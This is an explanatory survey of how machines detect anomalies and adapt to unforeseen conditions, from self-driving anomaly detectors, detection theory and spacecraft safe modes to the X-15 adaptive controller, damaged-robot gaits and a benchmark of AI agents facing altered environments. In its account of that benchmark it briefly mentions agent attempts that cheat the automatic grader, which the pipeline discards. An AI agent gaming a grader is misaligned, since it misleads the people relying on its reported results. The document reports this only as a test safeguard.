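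The method detects only departures from what the model has learned to predict. In *SENSE-VAD*, Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz (2026) tested one such detector on driving scenes, most of them simulated, where the danger lies in how people relate to one another, such as a child running away from a guardian. The detector, trained on normal footage to predict the next frame, had an AUC of 44.56%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing would give 50%. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the detector measured surprising motion, and a child runs away from a parent about as fast as towards one.

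### Measuring the distance from past experience

For systems that learn from data, engineers often ask how far an input lies from everything the system has met before. An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, give a detector of this kind in full:

1. They collect descriptions of scenes in which the robot worked reliably. A language model turns each into a vector $e_i$, a list of numbers, in such a way that descriptions with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions.
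2. While the robot runs, the same model turns the current scene into a vector $e_t$.
3. The score is the negative of the closest match:

$$s(e_t) = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert e_t \rVert}.$$

4. To set the threshold, they score each stored scene against all the others and take the 95th percentile. A higher score raises an alarm.

Suppose each scene is a vector of two numbers, the stored scenes are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the threshold is $-0.9$. A new scene at $(0.6, 0.8)$ has similarities of 0.6 and 0.96, so its score is $-0.96$ and the robot carries on. A scene at $(0, 1)$ has similarities of 0 and 0.6, so its score is $-0.6$, which is above the threshold and triggers the alarm.

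This detector did better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a scene was normal, as long as the stored scenes covered enough of the ordinary objects. It also ran 20 times a second on a small onboard computer. However, a 95th-percentile threshold flags about 5% of normal scenes by construction. At 20 checks a second, that averages one false alarm per second, although the alarms would come in bursts because consecutive camera frames are nearly identical.

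### Asking a model whether the scene is abnormal

The newest detectors check whether a machine's assumptions have failed by prompting a language or vision-language model in words. These models are trained on a large part of the internet, so they may correctly treat traffic lights on the back of a lorry as cargo rather than working signals, even if no driving data included such a lorry.

How engineers prompt a model can affect how many abnormal scenes it catches. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) had a model describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather separately before judging whether a scene was abnormal. This raised the share of abnormal scenes it caught by about 18.5 percentage points over plain prompting. They then used the method to label thousands of real driving images, with people correcting many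 of the labels, and trained a smaller model on the labeled images.

In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) look for anomalies in the car's behaviour instead of the scene. Their model receives a video cut off before the outcome and generates the action a driver should take. It then receives a description of what the car did and checks whether the two agree. In one clip, a car on a motorway brakes to a halt for a stop sign painted on a billboard. The model's generated action was to continue, so it reports an anomaly.

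Nguyen and colleagues asked a small vision-language model four questions about still frames. When asked whether the scene contained anything dangerous or unusual, the model answered yes for every frame, including the normal ones.

| Test | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Brusnicki and colleagues, trained model, real images | 90.8% | about 3.2% |
| Adejumo and colleagues, expected action against actual | 77.3% | 12.0% |
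| Adejumo and colleagues, video alone | 53.6% | 7.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, average of four questions | 67.6% | 76.2% |

(Brusnicki and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.8% instead of a false-alarm rate. The 3.2% follows if exactly half their test images were abnormal.)

The rows are not directly comparable, because each team chose its own scenes and its own definition of "abnormal". The model in the last row was small, and it is hard to tell from a still frame whether a child is running away from somebody. A weakness of the best row is that the model's training and test images came from the same collection. Adejumo and colleagues tested on 235 computer-generated clips from only 15 families of scenario. In all these tests, the researchers had thought of the anomalies or at least recognised them in the data, so the figures don't directly measure how well a detector would do on a condition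 nobody has thought of.

Different models can also give very different estimates for the same scene. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that four language models put the probability of an anomaly in one driving scene at 5%, 6%, 10% and 90%.

Speed is another problem. In a variant of their main test, Adejumo and colleagues measured a median delay of 46.9 seconds on a data-centre chip. A car at 45 miles per hour covers more than 900 metres in that time. A monitor this slow can't prevent a crash, though it can help engineers find failures in recordings.

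### Odd but harmless, normal but dangerous

A designer wants to know whether an assumption that matters has failed, and even a fast and perfectly accurate measure of oddness would not measure that. A chief executive's salary lies far from everyone else's on the payroll, but Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) point out in *AI Autonomy* that it is a known outlier, not a novelty. Adejumo and colleagues built their test around the same difficulty. A car advertisement with glowing brake lights on a digital billboard is odd, but a self-driving car should drive on. A fire hose lying across the lane can look like flat debris, but the car has to stop because the hose may be carrying water to a fire.

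Their monitor handled the first type far better than the second. In the variant run, it caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard. A safety device should be better at catching the second type, but needless reactions also matter, because a car that brakes hard on a motorway for a picture of brake lights may be hit from behind.

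Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a related criticism of detectors that rely on a trained classifier. Some of these detectors treat an uncertain classification as a sign that the input is new. But a classifier can give an uncertain result for a blurred picture of a familiar animal, or a confident wrong one for an animal that was not in its training data. Other detectors measure how far an input is from the training data in the classifier's internal representation. That representation keeps the features needed to separate the training categories and may discard those that distinguish a new object. Li and colleagues find that larger models and more data do not remove these errors.

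### What normal data alone can teach

Is this a passing weakness of current methods, or is there a limit on any detector that learns only from normal examples? Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, treated this as a mathematical question. Training examples come from a normal distribution $D_{\text{in}}$. In use, the detector meets a mixture

$$D = (1 - \pi)\,D_{\text{in}} + \pi\,D_{\text{out}},$$

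in which neither the novel distribution $D_{\text{out}}$ nor its share $\pi$ is known. Detection is learnable, roughly, if some training method gets as close as one likes to the best achievable error rate as the number of examples grows, and does so for every combination of $D_{\text{in}}$, $D_{\text{out}}$ and $\pi$ under consideration.

If any combination of familiar and unfamiliar conditions is allowed, detection is not learnable. For example, a dry floor and a floor under clear oil can produce the same camera image, which a robot's detector must either accept or reject. Accepting it is better if oil is rare, and rejecting it is better if oil is common. The training data contain only dry floors, so they can't show how common oil will be. The method therefore produces the same detector whether oil is rare or common, and that detector is wrong in one of the two cases.

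Even when normal and novel inputs never look exactly alike, a detector can't always learn to tell them apart. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that in this case, detectors built from fully connected neural networks can learn the task if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Finiteness helps because, with enough examples, practically every normal input turns up in training and the detector can reject everything else. Every digital camera meets this condition because it can produce only finitely many images, but the number of examples needed is impractically large. Even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has $2^{100}$ possible forms, about $10^{30}$.

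They also give a more useful condition. If there are only finitely many candidates for the normal distribution and the inputs lie in a bounded range, detection is learnable exactly when the available detectors are "compatible". This means that for each candidate, a single detector can come close to the lowest possible error both on normal inputs and on every kind of novel input that might accompany them.

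Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved one of the earlier paper's conjectures. They showed that detection can remain impossible even when normal and novel inputs do not overlap and there is no preset limit on the number of examples the method can use. But detection becomes possible if every novel input lies at least some fixed distance from every normal one. They suggest that practical detectors may score well because the usual benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind.

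These theorems leave room for a good detector for a particular factory yard, but they rule out one that is reliable for every kind of novelty. To rely on a detector in unanticipated conditions, designers would have to know that those conditions will look sufficiently different from normal ones, and they can't check this without examples. The child running from a guardian is a case where the difference is too small. Two of the detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested measure distance from normal scenes, and both scored below 38%, well under chance, because the dangerous scenes lay close to the normal ones.

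### Why most alarms are false

Now suppose that someone has built an excellent detector, which catches 95% of novel situations and gives a false alarm in only 1% of normal ones. Suppose also that one situation in 10,000 is novel. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{novel} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.0094.$$

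In a million situations, 100 of them novel, the detector catches 95 of the novel ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, so under 1% of its alarms are real.

An operator who answers the alarms gets about 105 false ones for each real one, which at two minutes each take three and a half hours. Dismissing every alarm unread would be right 99 times out of 100, and most people would drift toward doing that. When a real alarm comes, the operator has good reason to expect another false one, and also needs time to take in an unfamiliar scene. If the machine instead stops at each alarm without asking, it makes nearly 10,000 needless stops to catch 95 real problems.

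Detectors whose error rates have been measured do worse. About one alarm in 350 would be real at the rates Brusnicki and colleagues achieved, and about one in 1,550 at the rates Adejumo and colleagues achieved. For half its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches 95% of novel situations could raise only one false alarm in about 10,500 normal situations.

A second check can filter out false alarms. Sinha and colleagues use their fast detector only to trigger a slower language model, which classifies the anomaly as dangerous or harmless. In tests on written scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. If a second stage with these rates examined the alarms in the example above, about 85 real alarms and 1,000 false ones would remain, so nearly 8% would be real. This assumes that the two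 stages make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic when both depend on the same camera.

The result also depends heavily on how common novel situations are. If a company moves its robots to a new site where one situation in ten is novel, 91% of the alarms from the detector in the example are correct. Alarms therefore deserve much more attention after a move than after years in the same yard, but the operator can't tell from the detector how common novel situations are.

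### Stopping and waiting for people

False alarms are tolerable if the fallback causes little disruption. In the best-known example, Sakichi Toyoda, whose family later founded the car company, built a loom that stopped by itself when a thread broke or ran out. Toyota made this a principle of its factories. When a machine or a worker detects an abnormality, production stops, and people fix the immediate problem, then look for the root cause so that it doesn't recur. Because the machines stop themselves, one worker can look after several. Shigeo Shingo, an engineer who wrote about the system, claimed that this brings 90% of the benefits of full automation without the expense of machines that correct their own faults.

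Like the thermostat, the loom responds to a symptom without having to identify the cause. Its surroundings also make waiting easy, because the cloth doesn't deteriorate and a worker is close by.

A spacecraft has no worker close by, so its designers program it to look after itself while it waits. In safe mode, it typically suspends its scientific work, keeps itself powered and at a tolerable temperature, and reports to Earth. NASA's New Horizons probe did this on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. Controllers in Maryland lost contact at 1:54 p.m. The autopilot had detected a problem, switched from the main computer to the backup, put the probe into safe mode and instructed the backup to contact Earth. Controllers regained the signal at 3:15 p.m.

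The probe had detected the problem and fallen back on its own, but engineers had to find the cause, with a delay of about nine hours between sending a command and hearing back. They found that the main computer had been compressing old data while storing the commands for the flyby, and the two jobs together had overloaded it. Nobody had foreseen this fault, which NASA described as a hard-to-detect timing flaw in the command sequence. Scientific work resumed on 7 July, and the probe passed Pluto on schedule a week later.

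Driverless cars have an equivalent called the minimal risk condition, a term from SAE International, which defines the levels of driving automation. It is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At Level 3, the car may ask its driver to take over, and as Sifakis notes, the driver must be ready to respond. At Level 4, the car must reach the minimal risk condition by itself, perhaps by pulling onto the hard shoulder, or stopping in its lane if it can't get there.

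### Where stopping is dangerous

What counts as "minimal" depends on the situation. A car stopped in a fast lane is a hazard to everyone behind it. One stopped in a narrow street may do no harm on most days, but it can delay a fire engine, and robotaxis have already got in the way at fire scenes. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to keep it flying until it can land.

Even a spacecraft cannot always wait for instructions after a fault. New Horizons could not turn round for a second look at Pluto, and if it had spent a day waiting in safe mode near the planet, it would have missed most of what it had travelled nine years to observe. For the flyby, the team therefore put the probe into a different mode, in which it would try to recover from a fault and return to its schedule. People had thus decided in advance when the probe should wait for instructions and when it should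 try to recover by itself.

Sinha and colleagues designed a fallback for a machine that must keep moving. Their delivery drone constantly plans routes to its target and to several recovery zones, such as a car park or an open field. When the fast detector raises an alarm, the drone follows a path that keeps those zones within reach while the language model decides what to do. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the zone the language model chose. It did so in only 23% of cases with a planner that didn't account for the language model's delay, and in 15% with one that started planning an escape route only after the danger was clear.

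Sinha and colleagues also prove that the drone will reach the chosen zone within a fixed time, assuming that their equations describe the drone's motion correctly and that the language model answers within a time limit. In the simulation they set the limit at 1.5 seconds, but when they timed GPT-4 reasoning step by step, it took almost 19 seconds on average. They could use a faster model or a longer limit, but a longer limit makes the guarantee harder to obtain because the drone has to keep the possible zones within reach for longer.

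The proof also assumes that the recovery zones are safe. The designers choose them, typically before the flight, and if a school has since moved its sports day to the open field, the drone can arrive there as planned and hurt somebody. Designers can build a fallback without listing everything that might go wrong, but they still have to make assumptions about where and when it will be safe. The machine has to rely on these just after detecting that other assumptions about its surroundings have failed.

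## Methods that let a machine adapt to what was not foreseen

A machine that stops or retreats to a safe place leaves people to find a response that works. Since the 1950s, engineers have also tried to build machines that find one themselves by changing their own behaviour while they run. Designers must still fix some parts of such a machine, and the methods differ mainly in which parts they let vary.

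### Adaptive control and the X-15

In adaptive control, the oldest of these methods, designers fix the form of a controller and add a rule that adjusts one or more numbers in it during operation. Starting in 1961, the US Air Force and NASA tested the idea under severe conditions on the X-15 rocket plane. A small movement of the X-15's tail turned it briskly in thick air, but at the top of its highest climbs, above 350,000 feet, the tail had practically no air to push against.

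A flight controller's gain is how far it moves the tail for each degree per second of error in the aircraft's rotation. If the gain is too low, the aircraft responds sluggishly. If it is too high, the controller repeatedly overcorrects and the aircraft oscillates. Designers can set the gain from a schedule based on air measurements, but the MH-96 controller on one of the three X-15s needed no such schedule. It raised the gain until the system was on the verge of oscillating, and was designed to keep it there.

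Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, give the quantity that drove the adjustment as

$$y = |G_f\,\delta| - k_{\text{set}},$$

where $\delta$ is the controller's output, $G_f$ is a filter that passes only oscillations near the frequency at which instability would appear, and $k_{\text{set}}$ is the largest acceptable oscillation. The MH-96 adjusted the gain $k$ continuously. A simplified version in steps is

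$$k_{\text{new}} = k - c\,y,$$

where $c$ sets the size of the steps. Let $k = 1$, $c = 0.5$ and $k_{\text{set}} = 0.5$. If the oscillation measures 0.3, then $y = -0.2$ and the gain rises to 1.1. If the aircraft then descends into thicker air and the oscillation grows to 0.9, $y = 0.4$ and the gain falls to 0.9.

This rule adjusts the gain according to the oscillation, so it doesn't matter what has changed the tail's effect. If the tail loses three quarters of its effect, the oscillation dies away and the rule raises the gain until the oscillation returns, at roughly four times the original gain, unless the gain reaches its maximum first. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the designers did not need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics beforehand, and that the system compensated adequately when engineers changed the aircraft's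 configuration.

The MH-96 flew 65 times. Pilots generally rated the X-15 that carried it as highly as the other two or higher, and the improvement was greatest during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest. They mostly did not notice when electronic components failed in flight, because the system had duplicate channels and adjusted its gain to compensate. This was an achievement, but Norman complained about the same silent compensation in autopilots.

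The pilot, Major Michael Adams, died on the last of the 65 flights, on 15 November 1967. The aircraft was carrying an experiment with a commercially made motor, which had caused no trouble on earlier flights at lower altitudes. The experiment's designers did not know that the motor contained a high-voltage component. A minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor unexpectedly began to arc in the thin air and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes.

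*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) sets out what followed almost second by second. Malfunction lights came on, and the aircraft's nose drifted to the right. Ground control kept telling Adams that he looked good. Adams had switched his main attitude instrument to a rarely used mode, and later seems to have responded to it as if it were in the normal one. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin, upside down in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, swinging the control surfaces to the limits of their travel as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

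Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft, so the adaptive controller was the direct cause of the break-up. But they blame the arcing motor for starting the trouble, and they think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions showed. They also say that Adams had forgotten to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillations. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

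The adjustment rule should have lowered the gain in response to the oscillation. But the rule relies on control surfaces that can keep up with their commands, and these were already moving at their maximum rate. NASA lists a related weakness among the system's disadvantages. In flight, the gain sometimes rose above its critical value, and mechanical imperfections and electrical saturation then made the aircraft's motions grow. The MH-96 could therefore adapt to a wide range of air conditions that nobody had tabulated, but it failed when an assumption behind the adaptation no longer held.

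Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight, representing the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated MH-96 lost control much as the real one had, whereas a modern adaptive controller recovered and completed the manoeuvre. Their claim that all the X-15's flights would have ended safely with modern controllers goes too far. Their equations include terms for lost control effectiveness and for the limits of the surfaces' movement, so they had prepared the new controller for the kind of failure they then simulated, which they could anticipate because the accident had already happened.

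NASA has since used adaptation in a more limited role. On its Space Launch System rocket, a conventional controller with fixed gains provides most of the control, and an adaptive part increases the response when the rocket strays too far from its path and reduces it when unwanted oscillations appear. NASA (2015) reports that engineers tested the software in 2013 on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket on more than 100 trajectories, including extreme scenarios. The engineers judged that the tests had successfully prepared the software for launch.

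### Searching a stock of gaits

Adjusting a gain is not much use to a robot that has lost a leg and needs a different way of walking. The usual remedy is for the robot to diagnose the damage and look up a prepared plan. This fails if the diagnosis is wrong or nobody has prepared a plan. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, skipped the diagnosis. Their six-legged robot works as follows:

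1. Before the robot goes into use, its designers choose a few dimensions along which gaits can differ, and a measure of performance. Here the dimensions are the share of time that each of the six legs spends on the ground, and the measure is speed.
2. A computer simulates millions of gaits on an undamaged robot and stores the fastest it finds for each combination. With five possible values for each leg there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, and the finished map holds about 13,000 gaits.
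3. When the robot senses that its performance has dropped, it picks a promising gait from the map, tries it and measures its speed.
4. It corrects the predicted speed of that gait and, to a lesser extent, of similar ones. Then it picks another.
5. It stops when a gait it has tried reaches more than 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

Suppose the map predicts 0.32 metres per second for gait A, 0.31 for a very similar gait B, and 0.28 for a quite different gait C. The robot tries A and reaches only 0.05. It lowers its prediction for B to, say, 0.12 without trying it, and leaves C almost unchanged. It tries C next and reaches 0.26. If no other prediction exceeds 0.28, the robot stops there, because 0.26 is more than 90% of 0.28 (0.252). It does so without having identified which leg is broken.

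The table gives median speeds in metres per second, next to those of a standard gait designed by hand.

| Condition | Standard gait | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four damaged conditions, recovery took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. Cully and colleagues claim adaptation in under two minutes, which is true of most runs, but the slowest 5% took at least 134 seconds. They also damaged the joints of a robotic arm in 14 ways, and the arm usually recovered its aim in under 30 seconds.

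The robot's designers expected damage in general but prepared no response to any particular injury. They did prepare the map, which was essential. When Cully and colleagues ran a standard search directly on the 36 numbers that define a gait, it found nothing that worked. The robot adapts quickly enough to be useful because the map limits its search to a stock of gaits. The designers don't have to choose the map's dimensions very carefully, since picking six at random from 63 possibilities gave similar results.

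The method fails when no stored gait suits the damaged robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a successor, reset-free trial and error, which relies on some of the intact robot's good behaviours still working after damage. This is mainly true of complex robots, such as humanoids or machines with many legs, whereas a two-wheeled robot that loses a wheel has few behaviours that still work.

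Trial and error also fails when there is too little time for trials. A walking robot has time for eight attempts, but the X-15 broke up 17 seconds after it began to oscillate. The robot will also use any gait that is fast enough, even a violent lurch that spills what it is carrying, unless its designers thought to include spilling in the performance measure.

Rapid motor adaptation needs no trials. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot in simulation while varying conditions such as friction, the weight of its load and the strength of its motors. One neural network controlled the legs, using a short numerical summary of these conditions. A real robot can't measure ground friction directly, so a second network learned to estimate the summary from the robot's recent movements. If a foot slips, the estimate changes within a fraction of a second and the robot adjusts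 its gait.

The real robot then walked on sand and through long vegetation, although it had trained on neither. The designers had listed physical quantities instead of situations, and sand affects a leg rather like some combination of those quantities. If a condition resembles no such combination, there is no correct summary for the second network to produce. Losing a leg might be such a condition for a robot trained only with four.

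### Learning in an open world

A walking robot can adapt its gait without revising its model of what is in the world. Researchers in open-world learning want machines to revise that model too. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (2020), by the computer scientist Pat Langley, proposes a research programme for building agents that respond to sudden and lasting changes in their environment. Liu and colleagues describe his proposals as blue-sky ideas that lack detail and an implemented system.

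Their own proposal follows a cycle of detecting a novelty, characterising it and adapting to it. They illustrate it with a robot that greets hotel guests by name. When the robot encounters someone or something it doesn't recognise, it has to work out what it is looking at. If it sees a person with luggage, it asks for the person's name, takes pictures and learns to recognise the new guest. It ignores a person without luggage, who is presumably not a guest. If it sees an animal, it notifies an employee.

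The robot can learn any number of guests that its designers never heard of. But Liu and colleagues write that each characterisation has a corresponding response, which may be to do nothing, so the designers still need to list the characterisations and choose a fitting response for each. A new guest whose airline has lost her suitcase, for example, gets no greeting. This hardly matters in a hotel, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong decision can carry risk.

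DARPA's SAIL-ON programme used much the same cycle but called the last step "accommodate". *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes eight levels of novelty that the programme's researchers distinguished: new objects, new agents, new actions by other agents, changed relations between several things, changed interactions between them, new rules, new goals of other agents, and new events. The agent's own goal stays the same, because changing it would defeat the purpose of the experiment.

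In their example, a simulated fighter jet has to destroy an ammunition store while avoiding two missile launchers. It does this reliably until the researchers increase the missiles' range beyond what the agent is used to. The agent doesn't recognise the change and keeps sending aircraft along the same route, where the missiles destroy them. Because it fails at this first step of the cycle, it never looks for another route, though finding one might have been easier than recognising the change.

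To measure such behaviour, the researchers run a sequence of battles and introduce the change after a certain number of them. A failed mission scores 0, an aborted one 0.5 and a successful one 1. This choice of scores determines how much risk is worth taking. An agent that estimates its chance of success at $p$ and its chance of failure at $1-p$ can expect to score $p$ by continuing and 0.5 by aborting. To maximise its score, it should attack whenever $p$ is above 0.5, even if failure means losing the aircraft. An air force might well want a different threshold if there is a pilot aboard.

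Tests in this programme's style have produced sobering results. In NovPhy, an environment for testing physical reasoning, people did far better than several kinds of software agent on tasks that contained a novelty. Some agents that were good at the normal tasks became significantly worse when a novelty appeared, and those that could adapt typically took longer than people did.

Like the tests of detectors, these tests probably overstate the machines' ability to adapt a little, because the researchers had thought of every change beforehand. Chadwick and colleagues prepare easy, medium and hard versions with missile ranges around 50, 55 and 60 kilometres. An agent that has learned to re-estimate missile ranges would do well on all three, but its success would be little evidence of how it would handle a kind of change that nobody thought to simulate.

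### Marron and colleagues' design principles

Marron and colleagues are more optimistic. They list principles for building general reactions and knowledge into a machine beforehand, so that it can handle an unpredicted event the first time one occurs.

One method is to write rules in abstract terms, such as "when sensing danger, get away". Engineers define separately which sensor readings count as danger and how each kind of vehicle gets away. A car in a city street might make a U-turn, while a factory vehicle might reverse. With 20 signs of danger and five kinds of vehicle, writing a rule for every pairing would take 100 rules, whereas the abstract rule needs only 25 definitions. If engineers later add another sign of danger, the rule applies it to all five kinds of vehicle.

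Another proposal is to give a machine responsibilities as well as goals. A driverless taxi whose only goal is to complete its trip could drop the passenger at the kerb if it can't finish. If it is also responsible for the passenger's safety, it should look for an alternative, such as driving to a railway station or calling another taxi, as a person would do for a friend in a foreign city.

Other principles concern the information a machine has about itself. A machine can record what it has tried and detect when it has returned to an earlier state, so that it does not repeat a failed action the way a fly keeps hitting a window. The agent in the fighter-jet example would have benefited from this, since losing several aircraft on one route is a strong reason to try something else. A machine should also have a general description of what its sensors and motors can do, so that it can use them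 for purposes other than the ones they were installed for.

Several principles involve treating the machine as a member of society. It can ask for help, and passers-by should be able to help it even when it hasn't detected that it needs help, for example by calling a contact listed on a sticker on its side. It can negotiate, as drivers do when one of them is in the wrong lane. It can also copy others. If a driverless car is in an empty lane and the neighbouring lane is full of queuing cars, Marron and colleagues say it should probably join the queue, because its own lane is likely to be blocked further on.

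This is sensible advice, but Marron and colleagues report no tests of it. They compiled the list from discussions with scientists and professionals, and extended it after a workshop for students. A principle can also mislead. For example, the queuing cars may be waiting for a ferry that the driverless car doesn't need to take.

One of their examples shows how much depends on the definitions. They suggest that a machine should classify unfamiliar things by their properties, so that it can respond to a snake even if it has no category for snakes. They define a dangerous species as any living thing that has big eyes or big teeth, or that can crawl. This definition includes snakes, but also owls and babies. They intended it only as an illustration, and an engineer could improve it, but every improved version will still be somebody's guess about what future dangers have in common.

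### Robots with broad training

A machine with broad general knowledge might not need such definitions, so developers have started to train robots on material far beyond the robots' own tasks. They take a model trained on text and pictures from the internet and train it further on recordings of robots at work, until it can turn a camera image and an instruction into movements.

In *RT-2* (2023), Google DeepMind tested one such model on objects, backgrounds and surroundings that were not in its robot recordings. It succeeded in 62% of trials, compared with 32% for a predecessor without the internet training. When asked for an improvised hammer, a version of the model that reasoned in words before acting chose a rock, although no engineer had written a rule that rocks can replace hammers.

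In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested its robots in homes that were absent from the training data, on jobs such as putting dishes in the sink. The robots did better in new homes as the company added more homes to the training data. With about 100 training homes, they did nearly as well as a model that had also trained in the test homes.

These are the companies' own results, and they only partly concern unanticipated conditions. The designers knew that their customers would have different kitchens, so they collected data from 100 homes. The improvised hammer is a better example because the researchers devised that test after training. However, the robot only had to pick up a rock, and it could already pick things up.

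### What the designers still choose

In each of these methods, the machine can deal with events its designers did not foresee, but the designers chose what it could do in response and how it would measure success. In *Adaptation to the Unforeseen*, Vassev and Hinchey recommend that designers deliberately limit how far a system may adapt, so that essential properties such as safety always hold, and require a human decision for any change beyond that limit. They also suggest that a system should sort situations and behaviours into classes instead of handling each one separately.

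Either choice can make adaptation fail. Adapting is useless if nothing the machine can do would help, as Ashby's law implies. A poor measure of success can be worse, because the machine then adapts efficiently to the wrong thing. Vassev and Hinchey give the example of an email filter that learns from what its user deletes. The user deletes many messages after reading them, to keep the mailbox tidy, and the filter begins to hide messages that the user wants. The MH-96 also had a narrow measure. Its basic job was to make the aircraft rotate at the rate the pilot asked for, so the aircraft could be pointing in the wrong direction without any error for the controller to correct. Holding a heading was a separate function that the pilot had to select.

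Researchers disagree about whether broad training removes the first of these limits, on what the machine can do, or only gives the machine more options within it. Vassev and Hinchey find it hard to imagine a human-built system that adapts to everything unforeseen, since "unforeseen" means whatever the builders failed to think of. They wrote in 2017, before the models described above, but their argument doesn't depend on the technology. *RT-2* reports a similar limit in practice. Internet training gave the robot no new movements and only taught it new ways to use the movements in its robot recordings.

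Physical Intelligence is more hopeful and presents broad training as a route to robots that generalise to the open world. Marron and colleagues similarly count general knowledge of the world, such as gravity and how fast people walk, among the things that let a machine carry out functions nobody planned. Pretrained models now supply much of that knowledge without anyone having to write it down.

The sceptics are right that a limit remains, but it may not restrict a robot much. A robot with 100 distinct movements has $100^5$, or ten billion, possible sequences of five. If it can pick a sensible sequence for a new situation, it hardly matters that the designers chose the 100 movements. The evidence from 2023 suggests that broad training helps a robot choose among its movements much more than invent new ones. Robot models have changed quickly since then, and testing them on tasks that need a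 movement absent from their training would show whether this is still true.

The measure of success is harder to make adaptable in this way. A robot that learns by imitation is trained to match the people in its recordings, and the user's instruction tells it which of their jobs to do. The recordings and the instruction may not determine what counts as success in an unforeseen situation. Suppose a household robot has learned from thousands of demonstrations to clear a table, and finds a half-finished jigsaw puzzle on it. Broad training may well enable it to recognise the puzzle and pick up every piece without dropping one. But it may still be wrong about whether its owner wants the puzzle cleared away, and getting better at handling small objects would not make it more likely to be right.

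## How current AI agents perform when their environment changes without notice

Software agents are easier to test than robots because a researcher can copy an agent's entire environment, change one detail and run the same job again. Most of these agents are large language models connected to a computer's command line. Given a goal such as summarising some log files, the agent chooses its own steps, typing a command, reading the output and deciding what to type next until it reports that the job is done.

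### Breaking one assumption on purpose

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents cope with environmental novelty, a change in the environment that breaks an assumption behind a previously successful strategy but leaves the goal the same. For example, an agent might save its results in a folder called /workspace, correctly assuming that it can write there even though its instructions never said so. If somebody then makes the folder read-only, the same commands fail, but the agent can still finish the job by restoring write access.

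A change picked at random would seldom make a useful test. The agent might never touch the thing that changed, or the job might become impossible. The researchers therefore start from runs that succeeded. Their pipeline, AGNI, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for all the work that needs a language model:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. The task stays in only if at least one attempt passes an automatic grader.
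2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them that the instructions don't guarantee, such as that /workspace is writable.
3. It proposes changes that would each break an assumption, and implements the promising ones. In the example, it makes the folder read-only. It also writes a solution that works in the altered environment.
4. The pipeline runs the original reference solution, which has to fail, and the new one, which has to pass.
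5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times, with no word of the change in its instructions. At least one attempt has to pass. Every passing attempt has to show that the agent dealt with the change, and the pipeline discards the task if any attempt cheats.

The instructions and the grader stay the same throughout. Each agent under test then has a success rate $P_{\text{base}}$ in the original environment and $P_{\text{novel}}$ in the altered one. The adaptation gap is

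$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}.$$

In a further version of the altered task, the instructions state what has changed but give no advice on what to do about it. If the success rate there is $P_{\text{disc}}$, the recovery fraction is

$$\rho_{\text{rec}} = \frac{P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}}.$$

For example, if an agent succeeds in 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the altered tasks, and 81% of the altered tasks when the change is disclosed, the gap is 30 points. Disclosure recovers 21 of those 30 points, so the recovery fraction is 70%.

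### How much success the agents lose

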